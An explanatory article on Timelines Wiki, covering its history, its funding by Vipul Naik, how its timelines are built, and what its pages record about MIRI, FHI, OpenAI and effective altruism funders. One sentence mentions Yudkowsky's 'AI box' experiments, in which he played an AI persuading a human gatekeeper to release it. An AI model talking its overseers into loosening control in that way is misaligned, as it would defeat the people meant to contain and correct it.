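# Timelines Wiki: Vipul Naik and Issa Rice's chronologies of AI safety and effective altruism

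## What is Timelines Wiki, and how did it begin?

Timelines Wiki is a website of long, footnoted chronologies. Each page, called a timeline, covers one subject in a table of dated events, with summaries before the table and notes after it. The wiki has hundreds of timelines, on subjects as different as immunology and private foundations. Some cover AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, and the organisations that work on it. One covers the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Another covers effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good.

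Issa Rice manages the wiki, which includes hosting it, maintaining its backups, fixing its scripts and updating the table on its main page. Rice has also written timelines. Vipul Naik has commissioned and paid for many of the pages, and he writes and edits some himself. In *Sponsored Wikipedia editing*, Naik says that Rice manages the wiki "with some funding from me". Sebastian Sanchez, a friend of Naik, also writes timelines.

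### Paying for Wikipedia articles

The wiki grew out of an earlier attempt to pay people to write for Wikipedia. Naik had worked on timelines of technology companies in 2014, and he liked that skimming one showed him roughly how a company's products, users, finances and rivals had changed. In April 2015 he made a grant to Alex K. Chen, who had already written a number of Wikipedia articles. The grant ran to the end of that year.

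Most of the pay was meant to depend on page views. Naik paid Chen $1 for every 1,000 views of articles that Chen had created before 2015, and $1 for every 500 views of articles he created during 2015. If Naik had requested or approved an article in advance, and it met his standard of quality and completeness, he added a one-time payment, normally $25, which was as much as Chen would earn from 12,500 views of a new article.

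Naik lists three articles that earned Chen a single payment in this first round. One was a biography of the entrepreneur Parker Conrad, which Naik had not approved beforehand but found detailed enough to deserve the usual $25. The other two were timelines that Naik had requested. The timeline of Reddit, a subject that already interested Chen, earned $60. The timeline of Uber also started at $60, but Chen missed the deadline. Naik extended it twice, cutting the price each time, and eventually paid $35.

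Under the original terms, Naik suggested many articles, and Chen mostly wrote others that suited his own interests. Many of these were too short or incomplete to earn the $25. But they still earned money from views, so Chen had little reason to lengthen them or write the ones Naik had suggested. A thin article on a popular subject could easily earn more than a thorough one on an obscure subject. Naik first tried to fix this with a shorter list, giving each article a higher price and a deadline after which he would pay nothing unless they agreed to extend it.

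For 2016 he renewed the grant and changed the rates as well. The figures below are dollars per 1,000 views.

| When Chen created the article | Rate in 2015 | Rate in 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2015 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| During 2015 | $2.00 | $1.25 |
| During 2016 | n/a | $2.00 |

Naik now paid much less for old articles and the same as before for new ones. Besides these view-based payments, he kept a list of articles with a fixed price for each, and he replaced the separate deadlines with a running quota. By each Sunday, Chen had to have finished at least as many articles from the list as there had been weeks in the year so far, minus a fixed allowance. Chen could choose which articles to write and could work ahead, while Naik got a steady supply of the articles he wanted. Naik could change the list and the price of any article Chen had not yet started, but said he would rarely cut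 a price or drop an item on a whim. He thought the new rules helped both of them.

Rice was involved from early on, suggesting articles for Chen, helping with the mechanics of the 2015 deal, and advising on the redesign. Rice also began to write for pay. Naik's records show a $400 payment in December 2015 for Wikipedia pages on United States taxation, and work on immigration and global health followed. Rice had almost no experience editing Wikipedia at that point. Naik explained the site's rules on drafts and citations, helped find sources, and read the pages before they went up.

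### Recruiting more writers

By the spring of 2016 Naik had more money than he could spend on the writers he had. On April 17 he posted a call for paid writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people in that movement. He put global health first among the subjects he wanted, but also asked for pages on migration law, animal welfare, and organisations that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had given grants to or that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had considered. He argued that donors were giving tens of millions of dollars a year to global health charities but had very little to read that put the field in historical perspective. He also thought its history might show how a strange new cause becomes a safe choice for philanthropists, and that people working on other causes could learn from it.

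Sanchez learned from the post what Naik was doing and started to write. Within about a month, Sanchez had produced timelines of malaria and cholera and had also worked on ageing research and healthcare in China. Another writer, Jesse Clifton, took on animal welfare. That summer, Rice's friend Ethan used one of Naik's Facebook posts to recruit a group of high school students, but none continued past the summer.

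The timeline became the project's main form during these months. Rice wrote one on global health, which others then expanded, and Naik found that it gave him a quick sense of how the field had developed. While working on the timelines of global health and malaria, the writers kept finding programmes and organisations that had no Wikipedia article, and they later wrote some of those articles.

On December 16, 2016, Naik posted to the same forum again, asking only for people to work on global health. He had spent a little over $4,500 on health content that year and expected to spend between $5,000 and $15,000 in 2017, much of it on Wikipedia. The post brought in no new writers. In it, Naik also noted that some of the research would not fit on Wikipedia, which requires notable subjects and verifiable claims and bars original research. He suggested publishing the rest on blogs and Facebook.

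### The end of the scheme in March 2017

The scheme lasted three more months. Naik writes that it "came to an abrupt end" after it caused controversy among Wikipedia's editors, and he points to discussions on two of the site's internal forums. Editors use the Conflict of Interest Noticeboard to raise cases where someone may be writing about a subject in which they have a personal or financial stake. They use the Administrators' Noticeboard for incidents to ask for help with disputes and misconduct from administrators, who can delete pages and block accounts.

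Naik's history does not cover what the editors objected to, how he and his writers responded, or whether the administrators imposed any penalty. The terms of the scheme suggest some possible objections, though these may not be the ones the editors raised. Writers who earned money from views had a financial interest in their articles staying up and drawing readers. Naik chose most of the subjects, which included charities to which he and his readers might give. Many of the writers were also new to Wikipedia. However, Naik had been fairly open about the arrangement. His website listed Chen's rates, public lists gave the price of individual articles, and by late December 2016 he had a website that recorded his payments to each worker.

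The quarrel led Naik to stop paying for Wikipedia content altogether. He writes that much of the sponsored material remains on Wikipedia, which suggests that the quarrel was more about the payments than the articles. But this is the sponsor's own account, and even if it is accurate, a good deal of the material may have been deleted.

Naik's payment records fit the date he gives for the break. Rice earned $903 for work on Wikipedia articles in the first three months of 2017 and nothing for such work afterwards.

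### From Wikipedia to the wiki

Work moved to the new site immediately. In March 2017, the month of the dispute, Naik paid Rice $200 for moving content to Timelines Wiki. In April he paid Rice $155 for new timelines there, and in May another $120. The subjects stayed the same at first. Naik recorded both the April and May payments under global health and philanthropy, and global health had been the main subject he wanted covered on Wikipedia.

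The first pages on AI, the wiki's next subject, date from June and July 2017. By August the wiki also covered other topics, with Rice receiving $475 for timelines on United States politics and $180 for timelines on cryptocurrency. Rice earned $1,695 for new timelines in 2017, more than in all the years since.

By leaving Wikipedia, the writers gave up access to readers who had never heard of their sponsor. They also gave up the chance that strangers would improve their pages, though Naik had expected that to happen rarely. On Timelines Wiki, nobody would object to the payments, and a timeline did not have to meet Wikipedia's notability test, which could keep a small research organisation with little press coverage from having a page. Wikipedia had already deleted Naik's article on Animal Charity Evaluators, a group that rates animal charities.

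Payment by the view also seems to have ended. Rice's per-view payments, recorded as royalties, came to $41 in 2017 and $6 in 2018, then stopped. For the wiki, Naik agreed a price for each page, sometimes plus an hourly rate.

### What the timelines have cost

Naik lists the people he has paid, their tasks and the amounts on a public website he calls his contract work portal. Its page on Rice covers March 2015 to June 2025 and gives a total of $79,995.78. Only a small part of this can be identified as money for the wiki.

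| What Rice earned, March 2015 to June 2025 | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Stipends from Naik | $45,787.46 |
| Tasks for Timelines Wiki | $5,848.75 |
| Tasks for everything else | $27,090.62 |
| Commissions and royalties | $1,268.95 |

"Everything else" includes the earlier work on Wikipedia, programming for Naik's other websites, and small tasks such as sorting the data Naik keeps on his diet. A small share, $1,788.85, came from other clients, including the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Centre for Effective Altruism. The commissions reflect Rice's work recruiting writers for Naik and helping to manage them.

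From March 2017 to April 2018, Naik also awarded Rice a $1,500 stipend in almost every month, in addition to the price of each task. The stipends were not tied to specific pages. Some of that money probably covered time Rice spent on the wiki, but the amount can't be worked out from the records, so the $5,848.75 is best read as a minimum.

Less than half of even that minimum went to writing. New timelines made up $2,598 and updates to existing ones $54.41, together about 3% of everything Rice earned. A large part of the rest went to keeping the site running. Naik's year-end payments for hosting, maintenance and related improvements totaled $1,595 from 2020 through 2024. In 2024, he paid $50 for updates to the main page and $225 for hosting, in addition to reimbursing the server bill.

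A single timeline has usually cost between a few tens of dollars and a couple of hundred. The one on effective altruism is among the more expensive. Rice worked on it in 2019, lost interest, and collected payment in June 2022 for a version with 75 rows in its main table. The price was $60 plus $7.50 an hour for 20 hours, for a total of $210, or $2.80 a row. Sanchez was then to take over the page. For a timeline of private foundations, Naik offered $90 for a first pass of 60 rows, but Rice stopped after 15 and the two settled on $18. Most timelines seem to have cost $210 or less, since Rice was paid for new timelines in 15 months and received no more than that in 12 of them.

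What Naik paid for the first AI pages is less easy to see. Rice earned $125 for new timelines in June 2017 and $300 in July, but the portal's totals by topic have no line for AI safety, so they do not show how those sums divide between AI and other subjects. The later payments for AI pages appear task by task, and they are very small:

- In February 2021 Rice spent almost two hours reviewing the timeline of AI safety, for $18.72. Naik revised the page in response, and Rice then shared it on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI safety takes place.
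- In June 2022 Rice spent 33 minutes correcting and adding to the early history in the MIRI timeline, after new information had come in, for $2.41.
- In July 2022 Rice wrote an outline for a timeline of AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, for $7.41. Sanchez was to turn the outline into a full page.

Naik's accounts list the review of the AI safety timeline under LessWrong, so the wiki's total excludes it. Naik's own work on the timelines, including his revisions to that page, is a bigger omission. He does not pay himself, so his hours are never recorded as a cost.

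The figures also cover Rice alone, and by 2022 Sanchez was doing much of the new writing. That year Sanchez worked on timelines for the regranting programme of the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The programme let chosen individuals direct some of the fund's grants. Naik lists three meetings with Rice and Sanchez about this work between August and October 2022, and he paid Rice $62.52 for the time. Outside money may therefore have supported some of the later timelines, although Rice's page on the portal doesn't list how much Sanchez received or who paid it.

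## How is a timeline built?

Most timelines follow the same plan, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* has nearly all the standard parts. It starts with a coverage notice, which gives November 2021 as the end of focused coverage. The page also has rows for later years, but these are likely to have gaps.

The next section, sample questions, is experimental and is meant for readers who don't have a clear idea of what they want to know. One question is which Singularity Summits (a series of annual conferences) MIRI hosted and when, and it comes with instructions for sorting the table to find the answer. The section also lists questions that readers can't yet answer from the page, such as when some of the big donations to MIRI took place.

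The "big picture" section then divides the history into periods. The MIRI timeline has eight, and several overlap because four are the tenures of successive leaders and others are themes, such as the years of the Summits. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* has five consecutive periods, from "until 1950" to "late 2022 onward", followed by a short paragraph on each year from 2013 to 2023.

The full timeline takes up most of the page. Its columns are year, month and date, event type, and details, and readers can sort by any of them. Each page has its own set of event types, so MIRI's founding is labeled "Mission" on the MIRI page and "Organization" on the AI safety page. Some rows have no event type.

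After the table, charts and counts show how much attention the subject has received. The MIRI timeline includes mentions in Google Scholar, searches in Google Trends, frequency in books from Google's Ngram Viewer, and views of the Wikipedia article. Timelines Wiki's *Visual and numerical data in timelines* covers the limits of each source. Google Trends works badly for subjects without one settled name, such as AI safety. Google Scholar is often incomplete for the last three to five years.

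The Scholar table on the MIRI page counts only mentions of "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", which rose from 6 in 2012 to 29 in 2013. The organisation took that name only in January 2013, so at least part of the increase comes from the renaming. The Wikipedia chart avoids this problem by including views under the two earlier names.

The last section before the references, the meta information, names the people who wrote the timeline, links to the funding records, and lists what is still missing. On the MIRI page this list consists of working notes, one of which reads "who is Tyler Emerson?" (Emerson ran the organisation for about five years). More than 260 numbered references follow, many with the relevant passage quoted and the date the writer looked it up.

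### Following MIRI's mission through its tax forms

Another sample question is how MIRI's explicit mission has changed. To answer it, a reader sorts the full timeline by event type and goes to the four rows labelled "Mission". Each gives the purpose the organisation stated on its Form 990, the public tax return that American charities file every year.

| Tax years | Stated purpose, shortened |
| --- | --- |
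| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | Develop a safe, stable and self-modifying artificial general intelligence; support research and foster a research community |
| 2010–2012 | Develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI; support research and a research community; otherwise improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology |
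| From 2013 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, by doing research, raising awareness, giving advice and, "as necessary", building such an intelligence with humane, stable goals |

"Friendly" here means having benevolent goals. At first the institute's only stated purpose was to build a friendly AI itself. By 2013 building one was still on its list of activities, but last of four and only if necessary. A prose history could easily leave out that detail, as the big picture on the AI safety page does when it describes a mission that evolved from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI.

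The rows don't show why the wording changed or who changed it. Their dates are also less exact than they seem, because charities complete the form after the year has ended, so words listed under 2010 may date from 2011. Luke Muehlhauser, who gets much of the credit for turning MIRI around, arrived as an intern in April 2011, and the row doesn't show whether the turn towards theory came before then.

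The forms can also lag well behind the organisation's thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders, realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, but the stated purpose stayed the same until 2007. A reader who looks only at the Mission rows will miss this change of mind, because its row has no event type. They will also miss MIRI's April 2013 announcement that it would do less public outreach and more mathematical research, which is listed under "Strategy".

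The timeline dates the institute's announcement of its tax-exempt status to April 2001. In that announcement, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute's long-term purpose was to design and teach a "seed AI", meaning one that could improve itself. The institute was also starting to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects, work that its tax forms left out of its stated purpose for years.

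The last Mission row ends with a note that the wording stayed the same for 2014 and 2015. The note probably stops there because Rice had no later form to check when compiling the row in July 2017, not because the wording changed in 2016. The mission on MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), which covers 2024, still uses the opening sentence from 2013. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page lists the forms for every year from 2000 to 2022, which readers can use to fill in the years between.

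### How writers find and choose events

Writers mostly find events by reading. According to Timelines Wiki's *Representativeness of events in timelines*, a writer goes through relevant sources, adds any dated events, follows the references and runs searches. For the MIRI timeline, this meant going well beyond the organisation's own website.

Mailing-list archives were one source. Yudkowsky and others discussed superintelligence on a list called SL4, whose first email was sent in February 2000. Its archive supplied the dates of Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments, in which he played an AI trying to persuade a human gatekeeper to let it out.

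For websites, Rice relied on the Wayback Machine, which stores copies of web pages as they looked on particular days. The first copy of MIRI's site dates from September 14, 2000. If an address works normally in one copy and redirects elsewhere in the next, the switch happened between those two dates. The timeline gives such a range, June 16–28, 2012, for the move from singinst.org to singularity.org.

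Timelines Wiki's *Domain names in timelines* defends including domain names because registration records are easy to look up, help to date a renaming, and may be the earliest surviving evidence that a website existed. The page also acknowledges that these rows can clutter a timeline.

A few facts came from people involved in the events. Four rows cite a personal communication of May 27, 2022, from Amy Willey Labenz, who joined MIRI as an intern in 2009 and became its chief operating officer. Labenz probably supplied the new information behind the corrections that Rice made the following month. The rows cover her career at MIRI, including the discovery of an embezzlement. Readers can't check a private message, although the 2009 tax form also reports the theft.

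Writers then decide which events to include as rows. Timelines Wiki's *Inclusion criteria for full timeline in timelines* advises them to start thinking about stopping at 300 rows and to treat 500 as a soft limit, partly because longer timelines are hard for readers and browsers to handle. Some pages also set a threshold for inclusion. In August 2022, the Gates Foundation timeline included individual grants only if they were at least $50 million.

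The same guidelines encourage rows that an organisation would leave out of its own history, such as its first blog post, early mailing list discussions about it, or events at a competitor. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline coherence and editorial vision* also argues for "prelude" rows, which cover the time before the subject existed. The MIRI timeline begins with Yudkowsky's birth in 1979, and the timeline of the San Francisco area's BART rail system goes back to Emperor Norton, a local eccentric who had proclaimed a vision of a tube across the bay. Including such rows is a matter of taste, and the guidelines accept them only if the connection is worthwhile for the reader.

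According to Timelines Wiki's *Detail construction for full timeline in timelines*, writers should use the present tense, with "would" for later events. Each row must make sense by itself, because sorting the table can separate it from its neighbours. Writers should cite the primary source and include enough references for readers to verify each concrete fact.

They should also be wary of promotional material. For example, GiveWell's page of outside praise quotes *Half the Sky* as suggesting that donors use GiveWell. Reviews show that the book also suggested Charity Navigator, a rival that GiveWell had criticised, so a fair timeline row would name both.

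### Commissioning, review and version history

A public work list for Sanchez on Timelines Wiki, with entries from around 2019, shows how a page went from idea to finished timeline. Sanchez proposed subjects, and Naik could put a cross beside any that didn't interest him. Other sections listed the timelines Naik had requested and those that weren't ready, some of which he had returned with comments that Sanchez ticked off one by one.

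Naik noticed that the timeline of WikiLeaks had two rows about the Thai government blocking access to the site, dated August 18 and November 29, 2010. He asked whether this had happened twice or one of the dates was wrong. Sanchez found that the November date was wrong. Naik also asked Sanchez to cite the leaked files and outside coverage of them, because some rows relied only on a WikiLeaks website.

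Many of the other comments were about missing context. The timeline of Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups, had a row for the investor Peter Thiel joining but none for him leaving. In the timeline of food and nutrition in India, Naik wanted the twentieth century split at independence and again at the green revolution, and asked whether there was anything to say about tamarind. Sanchez had dealt with the missing Thiel row, but the comments about tamarind and the new periods were still unticked.

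Naik seems to have read these drafts as a curious reader who notices gaps. That kind of review catches contradictions but is less likely to catch a single wrong date. He spotted the Thai error because the same event appeared twice. If Sanchez had entered only the November row, nothing on the page would have looked odd.

Readers will also find it hard to see from the wiki how a page developed. Rice prefers to write on his own computer and track changes with Git, a program that records successive versions of a file. He then uploads the result, so the wiki's revision history shows only bulk changes. To find out when a particular sentence appeared, readers have to look through the separate Git history, which both the MIRI and AI safety pages point to. The AI safety page's Git history is split between an old location and a new one.

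### The Donations List Website and AI Watch

Two databases support the timelines. One is the Donations List Website, Naik's public record of charitable donations, which is the source for many of the funding rows on the AI safety page. That page cites a list of Open Philanthropy's donations, filtered by cause, 29 times. The list supports rows such as the $30 million grant to OpenAI in March 2017 and the $5.6 million grant to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in August 2016.

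The database makes it easy to add grants in bulk, since each entry already has a donor, a recipient, an amount and a date. But a reader who follows the reference lands on another of Naik's websites, one step away from the funder's own announcement. Naik also tries to list every donation he can in the database, while an organisation's timeline should include only those that changed its course or matter for some other reason.

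AI Watch, Rice's database of people and organisations in AI safety, is less closely connected to the timelines. According to Timelines Wiki, Rice made the first commit (a saved change in Git) on October 23, 2017, and started work on the web portal the next day. The wiki's guidelines don't name AI Watch, but they do discuss Org Watch, a similar site that records who joined and left various organisations. Writers can leave routine staff changes to Org Watch and include only the important ones in the timeline.

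### Are the events representative?

Counting a timeline's events is not a safe way to compare how much happened in different periods. Unless a page states otherwise, nobody guarantees that its events are a representative sample. Writers find most events by following sources, so events that are easy to locate and have definite dates tend to be overrepresented. One question that the MIRI page lists as unanswerable is whether the organisation had "done more things" in 2010–2013 or in 2014–2017, and Timelines Wiki uses nearly the same question to explain this problem.

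This effect can be large, as with MIRI's research workshops. In the timeline, 25 rows cite one list of workshops on MIRI's website, 6 of them from 2012–2013 and 19 from 2014–2017, so a single convenient list adds 13 more rows to the later period than to the earlier one. These rows also stop in April 2017, probably because Rice consulted the list that July.

The writers have only informal ways to make a timeline representative, such as asking experts whether something important is missing, combining similar collections of events, or including every grant above a certain size. The exception is a subject small enough to cover completely, such as Carl Shulman's publications. That timeline was meant to include every nontrivial work he had published when Rice wrote it, so a reader could fairly use it to compare his output across the years it covers.

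Comparing two timelines is even riskier, because different people may have written them to different standards, and one may be much closer to finished. An organisation that has done more can end up with fewer rows. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, had published only a handful of reports and articles, so its timeline included all the major ones. The Ludwig von Mises Institute had published hundreds of books and thousands of articles, with no clear way to tell which mattered most, and the first version of its timeline left out publications.

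## What do the timelines record about AI safety and effective altruism?

The timeline of AI safety is the wiki's broadest page on the subject. According to Timelines Wiki, Rice wrote the first version, Naik later expanded it considerably, and Sanchez added graphs. The writers say on the page that they try to include the launch of every AI safety organisation and most of Open Philanthropy's grants in the area, though small or recent grants may be missing. They aim to cover fiction and scientific speculation before 2000 as comprehensively as possible. From 2000 onward they are more selective, and look for commentary that was fairly notable or changed the conversation "in specific communities".

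In practice, the community often means LessWrong. One row covers the March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with powerful technologies, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The row gives the number of signatures, over 30,000, and the newspapers that reported on the letter, but it also notes that several LessWrong commenters explained why they weren't signing. The row on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI points readers to two posts by Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI every week. The page is very useful for learning how this community reacted to events, but it doesn't explain how the order came about.

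### From the Golem to AI 2027

The big-picture summary in the AI safety timeline labels the first of its five periods, until 1950, "Fictional portrayals only". The oldest row, dated 1630–1650, is about the Golem of Chełm, an artificial man who carries out orders literally. In one version, he grows enormous, and when the rabbi who made him tricks him into crumbling, the rubble crushes the rabbi. The label is not quite accurate, because the full timeline also includes an 1863 article by Samuel Butler on machines supplanting humans and John von Neumann's 1948 paper on machines that could build machines more complex than themselves.

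Scientists began to discuss AI safety between 1950 and 2000. The timeline's row for Norbert Wiener's 1960 article on automation also includes later responses to it. In 2013, a LessWrong writer noticed how closely Wiener's points resembled Yudkowsky's, and in 2016, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell credited Wiener with stating the problem clearly.

Of the 23 rows dated before 2000, 11 cite something by Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI from 2011 to 2015 and published his own timeline of early ideas about AI risk in 2012. Much of the page's early history of AI safety therefore reflects his selection of precursors, and a historian of computing might have chosen different ones.

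The third period, from 2000 to 2012, covers the first organisations. They had close ties to transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits with technology, and the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn provided much of their funding. From 2013 to 2022 the field became more mainstream and moved away from transhumanism. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out, OpenAI was founded, and Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy became major funders. The last period begins with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

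Rows become much more frequent towards the end. The first two days of November 2023 have four rows, which cover the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the American and British AI safety institutes, and a short post by the researcher Katja Grace. Another row, with the event type "Drama", covers OpenAI's dismissal and reinstatement of Sam Altman later that month.

The page has only five rows for 2024, none later than May, and 11 for 2025. One of the 2025 rows is for *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published on April 3, in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 with catastrophic results. The latest row, for May 28, 2025, covers a remark to Axios by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that nobody could stop the AI train but people could still steer it, along with critics' reply that trains have brakes.

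The biggest gap is in technical research. The closing notes list decision theory, Paul Christiano's alignment blog and the work of MIRI researcher Abram Demski as missing. According to the note on Demski, its writer didn't know enough to decide which of his ideas were most important. The notes also mention the shift from the term "friendly AI" to "AI safety" and "AI alignment", which happened too gradually to have an obvious date.

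### MIRI, from conferences to campaigning

Rice's first version of the Timelines Wiki page on MIRI dates from June 30, 2017. It uses the tenures of four leaders as periods: Tyler Emerson (2004–2009), Michael Vassar (2009–2012), Muehlhauser (2011–2015) and Nate Soares (from 2015). Under Emerson, MIRI moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, won Thiel's support and started the Singularity Summits. Vassar's period has dates but no description.

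MIRI held seven Summits, one a year from May 2006 to October 2012. It then changed direction quickly. On December 6, 2012, Singularity University, a separate organisation, announced it had acquired the Summit. MIRI took its new name in January 2013 and announced its turn to mathematical research in April. Five days later, it said its executive assistant was leaving because a research organisation had different needs.

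The conferences remained influential after their abrupt end. According to Timelines Wiki, they played a key part in getting the physicist Max Tegmark interested in AI risk, and he later co-founded FLI. EA Global, the effective altruism movement's conference, also took on some of their character. Amy Willey Labenz, the Summits' executive producer from 2010 to 2012, organised EA Global in some years.

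In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research private by default. Two years later Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, wrote that the research directions MIRI had begun in 2017 were progressing slowly and that it needed to change course.

In April 2024 MIRI launched a team to work on the technical side of AI regulation, starting with two people and planning to reach between five and eight by the end of the year. In May it published a communications strategy aimed at convincing the major powers to halt the development of frontier AI worldwide. In June, the last month the timeline covers, the agent foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant and worked on the mathematical theory behind alignment, left to continue independently. MIRI had thus parted with much of the research it had reorganised itself around in 2013.

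A contributor called Hith was expanding the page in 2024 and probably wrote many of these late rows. Naik reviewed the work twice on *Talk:Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2024). He wanted written inclusion criteria, which the page lacked, and thought its periods overlapped so much that they confused readers. In September he pointed out that the last period still listed Soares as executive director, although Soares had become president in 2023. In December he complained that readers couldn't tell why MIRI had changed its focus around 2023. He guessed that ChatGPT had changed everything around MIRI.

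Naik also suspected that MIRI's influence on AI safety had declined, and asked what the page could include to show this or to change his mind. Google Scholar counts give his suspicion some support. Mentions of MIRI barely grew between 2017 and 2020, from 128 to 138 a year. Over the same years, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, mentions of that institute rose from 230 to 496. But this is weak evidence, because MIRI chose to publish less from 2018, and an organisation can be influential without appearing in academic papers.

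### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Rice wrote the first version of its timeline in February 2018, and later additions extend it to the institute's closure on April 16, 2024. The full timeline covers FHI's whole history, with dozens of rows for the years between 2015 and 2021, but the "big picture" overview has no period for those years.

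The inclusion criteria are unusually specific. The timeline is meant to include every research fellow, every website associated with FHI, and donations above about $10,000. Publications must show some sign of importance, such as a place on FHI's list of featured work or discussion by outsiders. The criteria exclude policy advice because FHI gave so much of it, but the timeline still has a row for its 2019 advice to a United Nations panel.

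The page is strongest on FHI's early years, with details as fine as the registration dates of Bostrom's websites from 1998 onward. It also shows how much the institute's interests changed. At the founding, Bostrom named three streams of work: human enhancement, global catastrophic risks, and better methods for studying big questions. Many early rows are about enhancement, including a project website, a series of workshops, and a 2009 paper on improving human cognition that had become FHI's most-cited article by 2011. Enhancement appears less in later rows. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and in late 2017 FHI started a programme on the governance of AI, which became an independent centre in 2021.

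The founding row leaves out that the Future of Humanity Institute, which lasted 19 years, was originally planned to exist for only three, according to its website.

### OpenAI and DeepMind

Rice (2018) started the timeline of OpenAI, and its May 2018 version had just two periods, one for the background in 2014 and 2015 and one for everything since. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI* now has four periods, the last starting in 2024, and its yearly summaries continue through 2025. By 2025, most of the events are commercial, such as deals with SoftBank, Oracle and Disney.

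The writers include most of OpenAI's blog posts, along with its products and partnerships. They leave many research papers to the talk page and include staff changes only when the person had a significant role or the departure had wider consequences.

Its most interesting rows have the event type "Team discussion" and summarise emails between OpenAI's leaders. In mid-2015 Altman proposed to Musk a "Manhattan Project" for AI, in which a non-profit foundation would own the technology. Altman and Greg Brockman at first hoped to raise $100 million. Musk pressed for a $1 billion commitment and offered to cover any shortfall. On December 11, the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was preparing huge counteroffers to OpenAI's staff, and suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

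These rows show that competition with DeepMind shaped OpenAI from its first day, which readers would not guess from the launch announcement's talk of benefiting humanity. The AI safety page is useful on OpenAI's later troubles over safety. Its last row for 2024 covers the departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and the agreements under which former employees risked losing equity if they criticised the company.

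Sanchez's *Timeline of DeepMind* (2018) presents the laboratory mainly through its achievements. It begins in 1997, with Demis Hassabis as a young chess prodigy. As of about June 2019, it divided DeepMind's history into only two periods, from 2010 to 2014 as a little-known British start-up and from 2014 as part of Google. The page is useful for dating results in games. For instance, a row for February 2019 covers AlphaStar, a program that, according to the page, beat professional players of the video game StarCraft II ten times in a row.

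### Smaller pages

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* is an example of a page that its writers started and then left. Rice wrote the first version, on the Berkeley centre known as CHAI, with a single period, "2016–present", and 11 rows, including one for a new logo. The last row is for a workshop planned for April 28–29, 2018, so the page covers less than two years of CHAI's history. It also records the start of the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly research summary that grew out of emails within CHAI.

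Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* is far longer and runs from March 2014 to December 2024. It has no author note. The inclusion criteria cover 17 event types, and the "Big picture" section splits the history at 2020. The page is useful on FLI's first grants programme. Musk gave $10 million in January 2015, and that July FLI awarded $7 million to 37 projects. Google Scholar mentions of FLI more than doubled in 2023, the year of the pause letter, from 511 to 1,150. Some of the later rows need checking before anyone relies on them.

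Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute* has an empty "Big picture" section but gives some detail on how the organisation began. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, put a collection of essays online in 2006. In July 2013 he ran a Facebook poll to choose a name for a new group that would study suffering in the future, and the institute started that month.

Timelines Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Timeline* covers the technology itself. Its last period starts in 2011, when IBM's Watson won the quiz show Jeopardy, so Watson and ChatGPT fall in the same period.

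### Effective altruism and its money

The timelines cover effective altruism mostly through its funders. Sanchez's *Timeline of GiveWell* (2017) covers the origins of the largest, Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since November 2025). GiveWell struggled at first, then became established and formed a partnership with Good Ventures, a foundation. Together they created GiveWell Labs, which became Open Philanthropy.

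The pages on AI safety, MIRI, CHAI and FHI include these grants from Open Philanthropy:

| Date | Recipient | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2016 | CHAI | $5.6 million |
| August 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 |
| December 2016 | AI Impacts, a forecasting project | $32,000 |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million |
| March 2017 | FHI | $1,995,425 |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |
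| February 2019 | MIRI | $2,112,500 over two years |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $55 million over five years |
| February 2020 | MIRI | $7,703,750 over two years |

The list is incomplete, but about $85 million of the roughly $107 million it includes went to two recipients, OpenAI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group. The grant to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was for general support, so it also paid for work on other risks.

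MIRI received about $14 million in four grants, and the rows around them give the background. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders, published a long post on why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. When Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in 2016, it still had "strong reservations" about the research. It gave two reasons for making a much larger grant in 2017. A leading machine learning researcher had reviewed one of MIRI's papers very favourably, and Open Philanthropy now had enough other grantees that funding MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. The 2020 grant included $1.46 million from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX.

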